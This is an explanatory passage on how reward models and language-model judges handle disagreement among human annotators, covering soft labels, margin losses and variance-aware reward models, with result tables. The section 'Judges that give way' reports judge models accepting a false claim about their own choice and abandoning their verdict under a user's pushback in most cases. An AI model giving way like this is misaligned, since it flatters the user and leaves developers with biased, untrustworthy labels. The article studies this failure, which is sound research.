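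If a developer uses personas anyway, adding more of them seems better than describing each in more detail. *More Is Not More* (2026) split 20 personas into four groups and found that roughly three quarters of the kinds of opinion in each group appeared in no other group. The study measured the range of opinions, though, and personas can express different opinions while making the same factual mistakes.

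### Judges that give way

Wu tested whether language models stick to their preferences. Fifteen models from eight providers chose the better response in each of 200 HH-RLHF pairs and explained their choices. Wu then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other response. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0%.

Some models apparently detected the switch by rereading their own explanations. When Wu had them give a choice without reasons, four models became significantly more likely to accept the switch. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

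In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said he thought the other response was much better and the model should reconsider. The median model switched to that response 91.4% of the time. This figure covers 13 models because a coding error mixed the two conditions for the remaining two models.

The 91.4% suggests a way for many judges to fail together, though it isn't an error rate for ordinary labelling, where nobody argues with the judge. If the developer's instructions hint at a preferred answer, every model that reads them may be biased in the same direction, and adding judges won't cancel the error. Wu warns against assuming that language models can simply replace human annotators.

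### When differences in taste look like noise

A more varied pool adds real differences in taste as well as different mistakes, and a reward model that gives each response a single score can't separate the two. Suppose 60% of users want short answers, 40% want detailed ones, and all of them label carefully. Reinforcement learning with β = 0.1 would turn an even mix of short and detailed responses into one that is 98% short.

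In practice, pooling people's preferences may do less harm than this. When participants in *PRISM-X* saw one reply from each of four models, they chose the model personalised to them 31.8% of the time, the model fine-tuned on everyone's preferences 28.5% of the time, and the original model 22.0% of the time. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people with different tastes may also ask different questions, so a single model can learn which style suits which prompt.

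The loss is larger on prompts with several good answers. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked three annotators to estimate how ten people would split on each of 150 pairs, then compared the estimates with a reward model's predictions. The correlation between the two was 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 on prompts with several.

### Training on the range of opinions

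The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to use soft labels. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) explains that developers usually reduce several votes to a single "hard" label, but they can keep the proportions as a "soft" one. If three of five annotators pick A, the hard label is A and the soft label is 60% for A. A reward model that can fit its labels exactly keeps widening the margin between the two scores when trained on the hard label, but stops at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, when trained on the soft one. For a Bradley-Terry model, training on the soft label is equivalent to training on all five votes separately.

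Soft labels require several votes per pair. Padmakumar and colleagues simulated the missing votes by asking a Llama model to judge each training pair ten times. They then required a larger gap between the scores when the votes were more united:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), where m = |votes for A − 5| / 5

A unanimous vote gives m = 1, an 8–2 split gives 0.6 and an even split gives 0. Using m in the loss raised the correlation with people's estimates from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers and left it almost unchanged on the rest. However, m depends only on how much the votes agree with each other, not on whether they support the human label. If an annotator clicks the wrong egg recipe and all ten simulated votes reject it, the loss still trains the reward model to favour the wrong recipe by an extra point.

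Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict an average score and a spread for each response, whereas models trained with soft labels or larger margins still give each response one score. A difference of less than 0.5 points between two scores counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 points as a strong one. The model learns averages and spreads that reproduce the share of annotators who gave each verdict.

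Suppose response A leads B by one point on average. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, almost nobody prefers B. If the standard deviation is 2, about 23% of people prefer B and 40% strongly prefer A. An ordinary reward model can't represent strong feelings on both sides, but this one can. Developers could use it to find divisive pairs and treat them separately in training.

The next table shows how well several designs identified the preferred response and how well they distinguished pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on in HelpSteer2. For the second task, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

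| Reward model | Accuracy | Detecting divisive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, every annotator's label | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Average and spread | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probability of each rating from 1 to 5 | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Keeping every annotator's label didn't help the ordinary model recognise disagreement, because the model also had to be able to represent it. The change that produced the gain reduced accuracy little or not at all, but even a score of 0.65 is far from reliable. Language-model judges also fail to recognise disagreement. On MultiPref, the judge Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73% of those they agreed on.

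A-or-B labels alone can't determine both the averages and the spreads, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the chance that A beats B unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) solves this by adding coarse ratings of individual responses, such as good, normal or bad, which set the scale. The ratings come from existing reward models or a language-model judge, so their shared biases could enter the data.

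Developers also have to decide which disagreements to preserve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a full distribution of quality for each response, but it aims to model disagreement only where annotators agree on which response is better. For example, one annotator may rate a pair good and normal while another rates it good and bad. This rule keeps many careless labels from being treated as real opinions, but it also excludes real disagreement about which response is better, such as when two users in five prefer the longer answer.
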